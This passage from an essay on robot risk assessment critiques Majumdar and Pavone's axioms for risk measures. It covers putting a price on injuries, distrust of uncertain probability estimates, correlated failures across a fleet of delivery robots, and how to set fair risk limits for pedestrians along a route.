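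Majumdar and Pavone argue that robots should satisfy a set of axioms because violating them can lead to unreasonable and unsafe behaviour. The examples above support this for a robot that values an uncertain tip above its worth or changes its route because of yesterday's earnings. But the axioms rest on contestable judgements. Majumdar and Pavone assume that all costs are expressed in money, so the agency must put a price on injuries before applying any of the axioms. Someone who thinks no number of deliveries can make up for an injury would reject the framework at that point.

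People's aversion to unknown probabilities may also be worth copying. A designer's estimate of a 5% chance of a fall may come from a simulator or a few trips, and a person could be right to distrust it. Under law invariance, the robot would have to treat this 5% like one based on a million trips, unless the designer included the uncertainty in some other way. But a robot that always avoided unfamiliar routes would again lack data about them.

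When a robot makes many trips, the cost of occasional repairs averages out and the designer has less reason for caution, as in the first example of the parcel robot. But if a company's thousand robots all run the same faulty software, they may fall on the same day. Their losses then don't average out, so the company has more reason for caution than any individual courier.

The company's and the courier's attitudes to risk don't determine what is acceptable to a pedestrian. Suppose three people live along the short route, and they would accept a 1%, 3% and 10% chance of a fall per trip. The average is 4.7%, but a limit at that level would expose two of them to more risk than they accept. The median, 3%, would still be too high for one. All three would accept a limit of 1%, but it would let the most cautious resident block a service that the others may want.

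A law-invariant risk measure would not help to choose between these limits, because it depends only on the probability of each total cost and not on who bears it. A robot that always passes the same house may have the same distribution of costs as one that varies its route, but it concentrates the danger on one household. To account for this, the designer would have to record each household's risk separately or include the unfairness in the cost.
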